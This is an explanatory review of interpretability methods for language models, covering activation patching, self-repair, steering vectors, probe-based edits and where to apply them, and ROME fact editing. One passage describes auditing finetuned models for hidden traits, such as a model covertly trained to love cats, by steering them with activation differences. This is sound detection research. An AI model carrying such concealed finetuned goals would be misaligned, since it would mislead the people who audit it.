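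Reading off-topic text is enough to prompt a model to correct itself, so the later layers may not trigger the recovery either. When the researchers gave an unsteered model the off-topic opening of a steered response, it corrected itself 7 to 13.5 percent of the time, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the steered model.

It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic afterward, with the steering still active. Steered text scored 8.7 for relevance when the model started from nothing, 30.4 when it continued an equally long on-topic passage, and 54.5 when it had just corrected itself. Having on-topic text to continue therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from processing inside the network.

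### Self-repair

Researchers discovered self-repair by removing parts of models. In an early case, GPT-2 Small completed sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". A few attention heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the final position. When Wang and colleagues disabled these heads, backup heads partly replaced them, and heads that normally make the right name less likely did so less strongly.

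McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same pattern for whole attention layers. When they removed one layer, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads in several families of models and tested them on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

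Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms. Removing a head's output can shorten the final state, and the last normalization step then scales up everything that remains. Some neurons in late layers also normally erase part of what a head has written, and they erase less when that output is removed.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that neurons of this second kind aren't reacting to damage at all. They studied four models that judge whether a statement is true or false. In each, one or two neurons carry slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons from its normal value (λ = 1) through a neutral value (λ = 0) to its value for the opposite statement (λ = −1). The contribution of a later component *r* to the verdict roughly follows a straight line:

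*E*<sub>r</sub>(λ) = own<sub>r</sub> + γ<sub>r</sub>λ

A component with a negative slope γ is a counterweight, which opposes the signal in proportion to the signal's strength. If a component switched on only after damage, its response would stay flat and then jump. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the response at intermediate values fairly well.

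If this is right, self-repair is a poor explanation for failed swaps. Suppose a component writes a signal *s* and a counterweight removes 30 percent of it, leaving 0.7*s* at the output. If the signal is −1 in the target run and 1 in the source run, the outputs are −0.7 and 0.7. Patching the source signal into the target run moves its output to 0.7, which matches the source run and gives a patching effect of 1. The counterweight doesn't lower the score, because it weakens the signal just as much in the source run. A steering vector has no source run to compare against, so a counterweight makes that intervention weaker.

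The evidence comes mostly from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues selected components that promote or suppress words related to truth. The effect levels off once the signal passes its value for the opposite statement, so the line doesn't describe very strong interventions.

### Different formats at different depths

A state moved to another layer can fail even if no layer undoes it, partly because hidden states tend to get longer with depth. In GPT2-XL, they grow by about 4.5 percent per layer, or a factor of 3.7 over 30 layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) explain in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that every layer normalizes its input, so its output doesn't automatically grow with the state. This makes it harder for later layers to change the state's direction.

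States get longer in later layers, so a steering vector of fixed length changes an early state more than a late one. A state moved from layer 40 to layer 10 is several times longer than the states normally found there, so the next few layers barely change it. A state moved from layer 10 to layer 40 is so short that what later layers add soon outweighs it. Rescaling each state to the typical length at its target layer removes this difference in length, but it doesn't help if the layers also use different directions for the same information.

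In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how interchangeable layers are by deleting single layers or swapping two neighbors. GPT-2 and Pythia models typically kept 72 to 95 percent of their top predictions, but deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions in every model. They regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding that converts tokens into the format used by the rest of the network. This fits the finding that trained readers did better when they received states after the second layer instead of at the input.

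From these results and several other measurements, they propose that models process text in four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins neighboring tokens into words and names | Attention focuses on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Works out meaning in context | Probes for word meaning are most accurate, but the logit lens gives no confident prediction |
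| Prediction ensembling | Turns meaning into likely next tokens | Many neurons promote particular tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Rules out unlikely tokens | Many neurons suppress particular tokens |

The boundaries are approximate, and one layer can take part in several stages.

In the middle of the network, swapping two neighboring layers did less harm than deleting one. Neighboring layers there must use formats similar enough for each to process the other's input, so moving a state by a layer or two should be fairly safe. The four stages are also consistent with the weaker results for late source layers in the Patchscopes attribute task, since a state from the sharpening stage mostly represents a prediction.

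### How much later layers depend on earlier ones

Csordás and colleagues measured how strongly each layer influences the ones after it. They ran Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, on 10 math problems, then skipped one layer and recorded how much the additions of later layers changed. If *d*(ℓ) is what layer ℓ adds to the residual stream in the normal run and *d*′(ℓ) is what it adds after the skip, the measure is:

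change at layer ℓ = |*d*(ℓ) − *d*′(ℓ)| / |*d*(ℓ)|

The effect of skipping a layer was measured as the largest change over all tokens and problems, so that rare but important dependencies would count. Skipping a layer in the first half considerably changed what later layers added, while skipping one in the second half changed it little. Yet layers in the second half mattered about as much for the current prediction as those in the first. They seem to adjust that prediction mostly independently of each other.

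In a second version, the researchers skipped the layer only at earlier tokens and measured the changes at later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network then had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. This matches the falling swap curves at subject tokens.

Through much of the first half of the model, layers tend to add vectors that point against the existing state, while layers in the second half tend to strengthen it. This could make early insertions fade faster than late ones. But this pattern is an average over whole states, and a layer can weaken the state overall without weakening the particular direction a researcher changed.

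*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applied the same test to models of protein sequences. Skipping early layers usually changed later computation more than skipping late ones, and in a model with 15 billion parameters, much of the second half had little effect on subsequent layers. In the protein model ESM3, however, layers in the first half also had relatively small effects.

The number of layers is a poor measure of the amount of processing. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps between the states of a shallow Qwen model and a deeper one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. The deeper model seems to spread similar processing over more layers. A state that needs 10 layers to become usable in one model might therefore need 20 in another without being transformed in any additional way.

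### States the model would not produce itself

A patch can also give later layers an input unlike any they normally receive. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose all normal states lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, including one at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of the first state with the second coordinate of the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They tested three common methods on trained models, including adding the average difference between two groups of states, and all three produced states that diverged from the natural ones.

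Many conclusions still hold if the divergence lies only in directions that don't affect later computation. It becomes a problem when it activates a pathway that natural states leave inactive. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that adds the outputs of three units and answers "A" if the sum is positive. Each unit outputs 0 unless its input is positive. Classes A and B have two natural states each, and the patch adds the average difference between the classes to a B state.

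| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches produce the intended answer, "A", but the first works through unit 3, which no natural state activates. This mechanism is unrelated to how the network normally recognizes A.

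Some effects of patching appear only in certain contexts. In an extended version of the example, the patched state produces "A" in one context but a third answer, "C", in another where no natural state would produce "C". Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far patched states diverge from natural ones and testing them in several contexts.

A whole state swapped at the same layer is at least, by itself, a state the model normally produces there, but a state moved between layers may be unlike any that its new layer normally produces. An early insertion gives unusual pathways more layers in which to affect the output, and they can improve or worsen the score depending on the case.

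### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

Patching along a single direction can succeed in a particularly misleading way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains this with a network that copies its input *x*. Its hidden state is (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries the input to the output.

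An input of 1 gives the hidden state (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the third number from the second run into the first gives an output of 5, as it should. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two numbers instead gives the state (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch succeeds just as well, although neither of the numbers it changes carries the input to the output in a normal run. The first number differs between the two runs, and patching along this direction turns part of that difference into a change in the second number, which affects the output.

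Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the name task. They patched between prompts that mention the two names in opposite orders and measured how much of the logit difference between the names the patch removed. A 100 percent reduction means the names have equal logits on average.

| What the patch replaces at the final position | Share of the difference removed |
|---|---|
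| All hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP | −8% |
| The best single direction in those activations | 46.7% |
| The part of that direction that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% |
| The best single direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |

A single direction in the MLP seems to represent the order of the names, even though patching the whole MLP doesn't move the model toward the other name. Removing the part of this direction that can't affect the output eliminated most of the patch's success. After a similar split, patching the direction in the residual stream still removed 127.5 percent of the difference.

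This MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of its independent directions have no effect on the output. This makes many misleading combinations possible. Makelov and colleagues expect them in most MLP layers that lie between two components exchanging the relevant information. A search for the best direction at each layer could therefore succeed at many layers that play no part in the normal computation. Makelov and colleagues consider patches in the residual stream less prone to this problem.

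### Telling these effects apart

These effects favor different layers, and most of them have a fairly direct test:

| Effect | Patches it favors | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers undo or recompute the change | Late | Measure the change along its original direction at every later layer |
| A vector of fixed length has less influence on longer states | Early | Scale the vector to the typical length of states at each target layer |
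| Layers use different formats | Those with a target layer close to the source layer | Convert the state with a linear map fitted between the two layers |
| Later tokens no longer use the patched token | Early, at tokens before the final position | Check whether the same late patch works at the final position |
| The patched state is unnatural | Neither consistently | Compare it with natural states and test it in several contexts |
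| The patch uses a dormant pathway | Neither consistently | Remove the part of the direction that can't affect the output |

The first and third effects are easy to confuse because in both cases an early patch fails while a later one works. Inserting the state early while holding the additions of all later layers at their values from the unpatched run can separate them. If the patch now changes the output as intended, the later layers were undoing it. If it still fails, the result is ambiguous, because holding the additions fixed also prevents those layers from using the inserted information. In that case, using the linear map with all later layers running normally is the better test.

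## Changing predictions by editing hidden states

To change one property of the output, such as the emotion of a text or the city in an answer, researchers often edit the hidden state directly instead of patching in another one. The best layer for such an edit ranges from the early layers to the second-to-last one, depending mainly on which token's hidden state they edit and how soon the effect has to appear.

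### Two ways to edit a state

The first way is to add a steering vector. A researcher averages the hidden states of inputs that have the property, subtracts the average for inputs that lack it, and adds the difference *v* to the state with some strength α:

*h*(new) = *h* + α*v*

Every state gets the same push. The second way starts from a probe and moves the state until the probe changes its verdict. If the probe is linear, with the score *w*·*h* + *b*, the shortest move that brings the score to *c* is

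*h*(new) = *h* + ((*c* − *w*·*h* − *b*) / |*w*|²) *w*

For example, let *w* = (3, 4), *b* = 0 and *h* = (1, −2), so the score is 3 − 8 = −5. To raise the score to 5, the edit adds 10/25 of *w*, which is (1.2, 1.6). The new state is (2.2, −0.4), and its score is 6.6 − 1.6 = 5. A state with a score of 4 would need an edit a tenth as long.

With a nonlinear probe, the best direction for an edit can differ between hidden states, so researchers compute the direction that changes the probe's output fastest, move the state a small step that way, and repeat.

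Both kinds of edit need a layer where the states represent the property but the model hasn't used it yet. In "The Colosseum is in", changing the city at "Colosseum" does little once attention has moved the city to the final position. At "in", the states in the first few layers don't represent any city. A steering vector could still insert one there, but the vector is computed from average states at that layer, which won't differ by city if attention hasn't moved the city to that position yet.

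### What probe-based edits suggest about early layers

In 2021, Tucker and colleagues used probe-based edits to test whether language models rely on grammatical structure. They edited hidden states until a probe decoded a different structure from them, then ran the remaining layers and checked whether the predictions changed to match. This check matters because a hidden state has so many dimensions that an edit can change the probe's output without changing anything the model uses.

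A 2024 study of how reliable such edits are found that nonlinear edits did best in early layers and linear edits in late ones. The XOR example shows how this could happen. Suppose the state is (*a*, *b*), and a researcher wants to change the XOR of the two bits from 0 to 1 with a steering vector. After a layer adds the product *ab*, the same recipe gives a different vector:

| State | Average where XOR is 1 | Average where XOR is 0 | Steering vector |
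|---|---|---|---|
| (*a*, *b*) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (0, 0) |
| (*a*, *b*, *ab*) | (½, ½, 0) | (½, ½, ½) | (0, 0, −½) |

Before the extra step, the steering vector is zero, so it can't change anything. Afterward, it works for both states whose XOR is 0, turning (0, 0, 0) into (0, 0, −½) and (1, 1, 1) into (1, 1, ½). We read the XOR by adding the first two numbers and subtracting twice the third, and the result rises from 0 to 1 in both cases.

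A nonlinear edit that raises *b* in (0, 0) and lowers it in (1, 1) would also have worked on the two-number state. So an early state can be editable even when no single vector works for all inputs. If language models behave like this, the transformations between the early and later states make a property easier to change with one fixed vector, but a nonlinear edit could already change it in the early state.

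This is only one possible reading of the 2024 result. Nonlinear probes are more flexible, which also gives an edit more ways to change their output without changing the model's predictions. The advantage of nonlinear edits in early layers is good evidence about the model only to the extent that the model's predictions changed too.

### Steering image tokens, writing style and finetuned models

Images give the clearest case in which earlier edits work better. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) steered LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which converts an image into tokens and processes them together with the text. For each of 50 random pairs of object classes, they averaged the hidden states at the image tokens within each class and subtracted one average from the other to get a steering vector. They then added a vector to the states of all image tokens at one layer and had another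 language model rate the descriptions. When they steered a picture of hay bales on a farm toward "pizza", LLaVA-NeXT described a picnic.

Steering vectors worked better in earlier layers. To find out why, Rajaram and colleagues set all image-token states to zero at a single layer. This ruined the descriptions in early layers, but had almost no effect on their coherence after layer 12. They conclude that the text tokens have collected the image information by then. Coherence is a weak test, because a model that had lost the image could still write a fluent description of something else, but the steering results also fit their explanation.

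Linear probes could identify the object class from the image tokens throughout the network, but changing this information at layer 20 has little effect because few later computations depend on it.

In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, to write scientific abstracts in a particular author's style. They computed the steering vector by taking the average hidden state over the author's real abstract and subtracting the average over a neutral abstract that the model wrote about the same paper, which keeps the topic out of the vector. They measured how often a classifier attributed the new abstract to the right author.

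| Layers with the vector | Attributed to the right author |
|---|---|
| 18–20 | 36.0% |
| 20–22 | 35.0% |
| All 36 | 2.5% |

The first two results differ by about two abstracts out of 203, so they aren't evidence that layer 18 works better than layer 22. The gain from steering is also small. On a separate test set, abstracts written without style instructions scored 31.0 percent, because the topic often reveals the author.

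The collapse from editing all 36 layers is weak evidence about whether early or late layers cause it. At layers 18 to 20, each vector is about a third as long as the state it changes. Repeating a change that large 36 times probably moves the state far outside its normal range, wherever the damage starts. Popp and colleagues didn't test early or late layers alone.

They also trained a network to predict vectors from three of an author's abstracts. These trained vectors scored 34.0 percent at layers 18 to 20 and 35.0 percent at all 36 layers. The main drawback of using every layer was lower quality. A language model chose the generated abstract over the author's own 89.6 percent of the time, compared with 97.5 percent for layers 18 to 20. At those three layers, the trained vectors were nearly perpendicular to the handmade ones, yet they worked about as well. The network could also set a different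 vector length for each layer. So the failure at all layers came from the handmade vectors, and other vectors for the same property can work across a much wider range of layers.

Steering in the middle of the network also works well for revealing what a model was finetuned to do. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied models finetuned toward a narrow topic or behavior. The researchers ran each model and its original version on random web text and averaged the difference between their middle-layer states at each of the first five tokens. They then added one of these averages to the finetuned model's states while it answered unrelated questions. One model had learned to express a love of cats from training on number sequences. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum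 physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

An AI agent that received the steered text and Patchscopes readouts identified the broad training objective for 91 percent of 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39 percent, even with ten times as many questions.

Minder and colleagues chose the middle layer because they expected the richest representations there. Their success shows that adding the vector at that layer works, but not that it works better than at other layers. The vector also only had to strengthen the finetuned model's existing tendency toward the topic. The researchers searched for the highest strength at which each model still wrote coherent text, so their choice of layer mattered less than it would have at a fixed strength.

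### The best layer to read and the best layer to steer

A common way to choose a steering layer is to train a probe at each layer and pick the one with the most accurate probe. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this on emotions in three models that accept text, audio and images. For each layer, they computed a vector for an emotion and added it to the hidden state while the model wrote up to 80 tokens. They set the vector's length to 12 percent of the hidden state's length so that the layers would be comparable. A separate classifier scored the emotion in the output.

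| Model | Layers | Best layer to read | Best layer to steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0–27 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0–31 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0–35 | 10 | 19 |

In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering had almost no effect in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27. The best single layers were 18 for joy, 17 for anger and 20 for sadness. The probe did best at layer 27, which is the last layer. A probe there benefits from everything the model has computed, but no later layers remain to process an edit.

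When only one layer was steered at a time, joy rose by 0.152 at layer 18 and 0.021 at layer 27, a factor of seven. This ratio is uncertain, because the 95 percent interval for layer 18 runs from −0.004 to 0.313. Wang and colleagues emphasize a larger ratio of about 26, but it compares steering at their four chosen layers together with steering at layer 27 alone. The full sweep over all 28 layers used more text and gives better evidence that the middle-to-late layers work best.

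The gap between layers 27 and 20 also makes the probe look like a worse guide than it is. The probe had already reached 95 percent of its best accuracy by layer 20, so a researcher who chose the first layer where it was nearly at its best would have picked the same layer as someone using the steering test. Across layers, reading accuracy and steering effect had a correlation of 0.45.

Wang and colleagues trained the probes on audio or images and tested them on text, so the reading score measures how well an emotion's representation carries over between kinds of input. The score of a probe trained and tested on text could peak at a different layer.

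MiniCPM is the most puzzling case because its best layer to read comes before its best layer to steer. But its best steering layer could be partly a matter of chance, because the model barely responds to steering. When Wang and colleagues added the joy vector to four of its layers, joy rose by only 0.022, with an interval that included zero. They still count that layer as evidence that the best steering layer always lies between 48 and 74 percent of the way through the network.

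They also propose a formula that combines the two requirements for an edit:

steering effect ∝ max(0, probe accuracy − θ) × max(0, remaining layers − τ)

The state has to represent the emotion well enough, and more than τ layers have to remain after it. With θ and τ fitted to each model, the formula correctly predicts layer 20 in Qwen2.5-Omni and is off by one in Phi-4, where it predicts layer 16. In MiniCPM it predicts layer 10 instead of 19. The two successes are weak support because two adjustable numbers had to reproduce only one peak. The fitted values of τ were 0 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 14 for Phi-4, so they aren't evidence that an edit needs the same number of later layers in different models.

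### Predicting the steering layer from a readout

A different kind of readout better predicts where steering works. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (April 2026), Billa proposed measuring how often the logit lens ranks the right answer first at each layer. Billa tested this on tasks with one-token answers, such as continuing "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," or "2 + 5 =".

In Gemma-2-2B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 25, the lens had zero accuracy through layer 15, then improved steeply between layers 18 and 24. Billa then computed a steering vector toward one answer at each layer and measured how much it raised that answer's probability. The table shows the increase at layers chosen in four ways. The last column has no values for two tasks because they had too few prompts with the target answer.

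| Task | Best of all layers | Highest logit lens accuracy | Second-to-last layer | Most accurate trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word forms | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Steering at the middle layer, the usual rule of thumb, failed: no vector at layer 13 raised the probability by more than 0.006. Always steering at the second-to-last layer worked almost as well as using the logit lens to choose the layer. The lens clearly helped only in arithmetic and geography. The targets for word forms and analogies appeared in only four and three prompts, respectively, so those vectors are averages over very little data.

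The trained probes failed to show where steering would work because they were more than 93 percent accurate at every layer, including layer 0, even though steering in the early layers had no effect. With 2,304 dimensions, some direction nearly always separates two groups of prompts. The logit lens is a stricter test because it only detects information that already points toward the right word.

Billa explains the success of the lens with an approximation. If *C* stands for applying the final normalization and unembedding, then

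*C*(*h* + *v*) ≈ *C*(*h*) + *C*(*v*)

so the vector raises the answer's logit if *C*(*v*) is high for that answer. This leaves out all the remaining layers, so it should work best when few of them remain. It probably also explains why the method favors late layers: both the readout and the test reward vectors that directly promote a word.

The last layer is an exception. In geography, lens accuracy was highest at layer 25, the last one, but steering there produced only 0.1 percent of the best effect, so the method has to leave this layer out. The lens accuracy there is also suspicious. After the last layer, the logit lens performs the same calculation as the model itself, so it should match the model's accuracy of 60.1 percent, but Billa reports 28 percent. One possible cause is that the software had already normalized the last state and the lens normalized it again.

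The lens can also help predict which properties respond to steering at all. Billa built 24 pairs of opposites, such as Europe and Asia or hot and cold, and compared each pair's highest lens accuracy with its largest steering effect. The rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from pairs where both values are near zero. Among pairs with a lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B and at least 0.84 in the other three models. Even and odd numbers were an exception in Gemma. Lens accuracy reached 0.27, but the steering vector didn't point toward the word "odd" and had almost no effect.

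A layer that works in one model may not work in another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families on tasks such as naming a country's capital or translating a word. It used task vectors, which are hidden states from prompts with solved examples, and function vectors, which combine the average outputs of selected attention heads. Both are meant to make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt.

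Even at the best layer for each model and task, task vectors reached 90 percent of the accuracy the model achieved with five examples in only 35 percent of cases. Function vectors did so in 52 percent, after a search that also covered their strength and the number of attention heads. The best layer varied widely, and some models didn't respond at any layer. Task vectors often had a high peak but a low average across layers, so picking a slightly wrong layer could make a working vector look useless. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in model features such as the number of layers and vocabulary size, but found no clear pattern.

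### Why edits fail when they are too early or too late

Popp and colleagues give the usual explanation for why edits to middle layers succeed, which is that later layers reshape an early edit, while too few layers remain after a late edit to turn it into text. The other experiments support parts of this explanation, but neither claim is true in general.

| Edit | Where it has to have an effect | Layers that worked best |
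|---|---|---|
| Object class at image tokens, LLaVA-NeXT 7B | At later text tokens | The earlier ones tested |
| Emotion, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Throughout a passage | 17–20 of 0–27 |
| Author's style, Qwen3-4B | Throughout an abstract | 18–20, in a narrow comparison |
| One-word answer, Gemma-2-2B | In the next word | 22–24 of 0–25 |

Later layers seem to reshape early edits, but this isn't always a problem, and the edit in LLaVA-NeXT depends on it. The remaining layers combine "pizza" with the outdoor setting to produce a picnic, much as they would if both were really in the picture. Later layers can process the vector in the usual way because it is a difference between natural image states at the edited layer.

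Early edits can affect the output more than later ones. Billa added small random changes to Gemma's hidden states during arithmetic problems and measured how much the logits moved. A change of a given length had 2.5 times as much effect at layer 18 as at layer 24, though some of the difference may arise because hidden states are typically shorter in earlier layers. Still, steering toward the right answer worked poorly in the layers where the output was most sensitive to random changes. The early edits in this task probably failed because they changed the output in the wrong way, an explanation that doesn't require self-repair.

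The second half of the explanation fails for one-word answers. In Gemma, steering sequences and analogies worked best at layer 24, with only one layer left. A vector that already points toward the right word needs no further processing. Joy or an author's style has to influence many word choices, so it makes sense that vectors for these work better with more layers left. In Qwen2.5-Omni, 7 to 10 layers remained after the best layers for the three emotions.

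Steering with a word's unembedding vector only helps where the model is about to produce that word. Rajaram and colleagues also tried steering image tokens with the difference between the unembedding vectors for two class names, but this worked no better than using random vectors. The model doesn't predict the next word of the description directly from image tokens, so a vector in the output format is of little use there.

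The number of layers remaining after an edit therefore matters less than the processing the edit still needs. If the edit is at an earlier token, attention has to move its effect to the final position. If it represents something abstract, the remaining layers have to convert it into a prediction of specific words. An edit at the final position that directly promotes the next word needs neither step, so it can succeed in a very late layer.

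### Editing a fact somewhere other than where the model stores it

If a researcher knows where a model stores a fact, that seems like the obvious place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on edits to the model's weights. Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to choose the layers for their editing method, ROME. The method changes one matrix in one MLP by adding a simple product of two vectors, *u* and *k*. For an input *x*, the matrix's output then changes by

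*u*(*k*·*x*)

ROME chooses *k* to match the MLP's input at the subject, so *k*·*x* is large there and small for most other inputs. The edit works much like adding a steering vector *u* only when the text mentions that subject.

Hase and colleagues used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, knew. One was that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain. For each fact, they ran causal tracing on five neighboring MLPs at a time and recorded the share of the lost probability that came back, keeping the highest value among the tokens at each layer. Then they used ROME to make the model give a false answer, such as "Sweden", with separate edits at nine different layers. The success of an edit is

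rewrite score = (*P*(after) − *P*(before)) / (1 − *P*(before))

where *P* is the probability of the false answer. If an edit raises "Sweden" from 0.01 to 0.90, the score is 0.89/0.99, or about 0.90.

Layers with large tracing effects did not have higher rewrite scores, so tracing did not show where to edit. At layer 6, the standard choice for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. Many facts had their largest tracing effect at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and a related method, MEMIT, normally edit, but edits within that range still worked.

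Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in the rewrite score each factor could predict:

| Information used | Share of the variation predicted |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Edited layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, the tracing effect adds only 0.1 percentage points. Most of the layer's 94.7 percent probably reflects how badly edits did at layer 28, the last layer, since ROME averaged more than 96 percent at every other tested layer. The figure therefore doesn't mean that success depends on finding one special layer. Edits at layer 28 are expected to fail because even a full swap at the subject has no effect after the last layer.

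These high scores also raise a doubt about the tracing result. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation left for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues' other experiments mostly answer this objection. They tried four more goals:

- returning the model to the answer it gave when noise hid the subject,
- making the true answer less likely,
- making it more likely,
- forcing the true answer even when noise hides the subject.

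They pursued each goal with ROME, MEMIT and ordinary finetuning of either one layer or five. On average, the choice of layer predicted 58.5 percent of the variation in results, leaving 41.5 percent that tracing could have explained. Adding the tracing effect never improved the prediction by more than 3.2 percentage points. The largest gain came from finetuning a model to answer despite the noise, the goal most similar to causal tracing. Even for that goal, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing result to choose a layer.

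The results were similar with GPT2-XL, a second set of facts, other measures of success, and a method that sets states to zero instead of restoring them. These results cover only short factual prompts in two fairly small models.

Causal tracing could still be right about where the information is. It measures which states can restore an answer in a run that has lost it, while an edit has to give a different answer the highest logit. Suppose an MLP at layer 18 adds 5 points to the logit of "Spain". An edit at layer 6 that leads to an extra 20 points for "Sweden" will change the answer even though layer 18 still contributes its 5 points. Tracing can therefore correctly identify layer 18 as important while the edit succeeds at layer 6. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that accumulates at others.

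ROME succeeds at layer 25, even though swapping hidden states at a subject token usually has little effect that late. ROME searches for whatever vector will produce the new answer, so the edit may rely on a computation that the model doesn't normally use. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the model stores the fact in that layer.

Tracing still helped with choosing the token. It identified the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it computes the edit from that token. Later steering studies also support the distinction between finding information and changing it. Billa's probes found the answer in layers where steering had no effect, and probes could identify objects from LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens in layers where editing those tokens had lost much of its effect. These studies changed hidden states instead of weights, so they don't retest the ROME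 result, but they make it less surprising.

### Choosing a layer for one edit

Suppose a researcher wants Gemma-2-2B to continue "Big Ben is located in" with "Paris". Billa ran this experiment, and its results fit the following procedure:

1. **Decide where the effect has to appear.** The answer should be the next word, so a late layer can work if the vector points toward "Paris".
2. **Compute a vector at every layer.** Billa used 20 prompts whose answer is "Paris" and 20 whose answer is "London". The vector is the difference between their average states.
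3. **Find the layers where the answer is readable.** The logit lens found no correct answers in layers 0 to 19, and its accuracy peaked at 0.20 in layer 22. Without the last layer, this leaves layers 20 to 24.
4. **Try the best candidate and its neighbors.** With the vector at layer 22, the model continued with "the heart of Paris, France". At layer 13, the middle of the network, the text didn't change at all.
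5. **Check the result on other prompts.** Half of the London prompts can serve to choose the layer and strength, and the other half to test them. A random vector of the same length shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the state, and unrelated prompts show whether "Paris" now appears everywhere.

The same steps selected layer 13 in OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers. Steering there changed the model's completion of "The capital of England is" to "Paris", while steering at layer 8 again had no effect.

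These edits probably promote the word "Paris" without changing what the model represents about London. After "The British government is based in", the steered Gemma wrote "Paris, France" and went on to talk about the French government. To make the model treat Big Ben as a Paris landmark, the researcher should edit the hidden state at the last token of "Big Ben", before attention has moved information about its location to later tokens. The logit lens at the final position doesn't show which layer to edit, so the researcher would have to test several, starting in the first half of the network. A better test prompt would be "The river next to Big Ben is the", because a vector that only promotes "Paris" shouldn't make the model answer "Seine".
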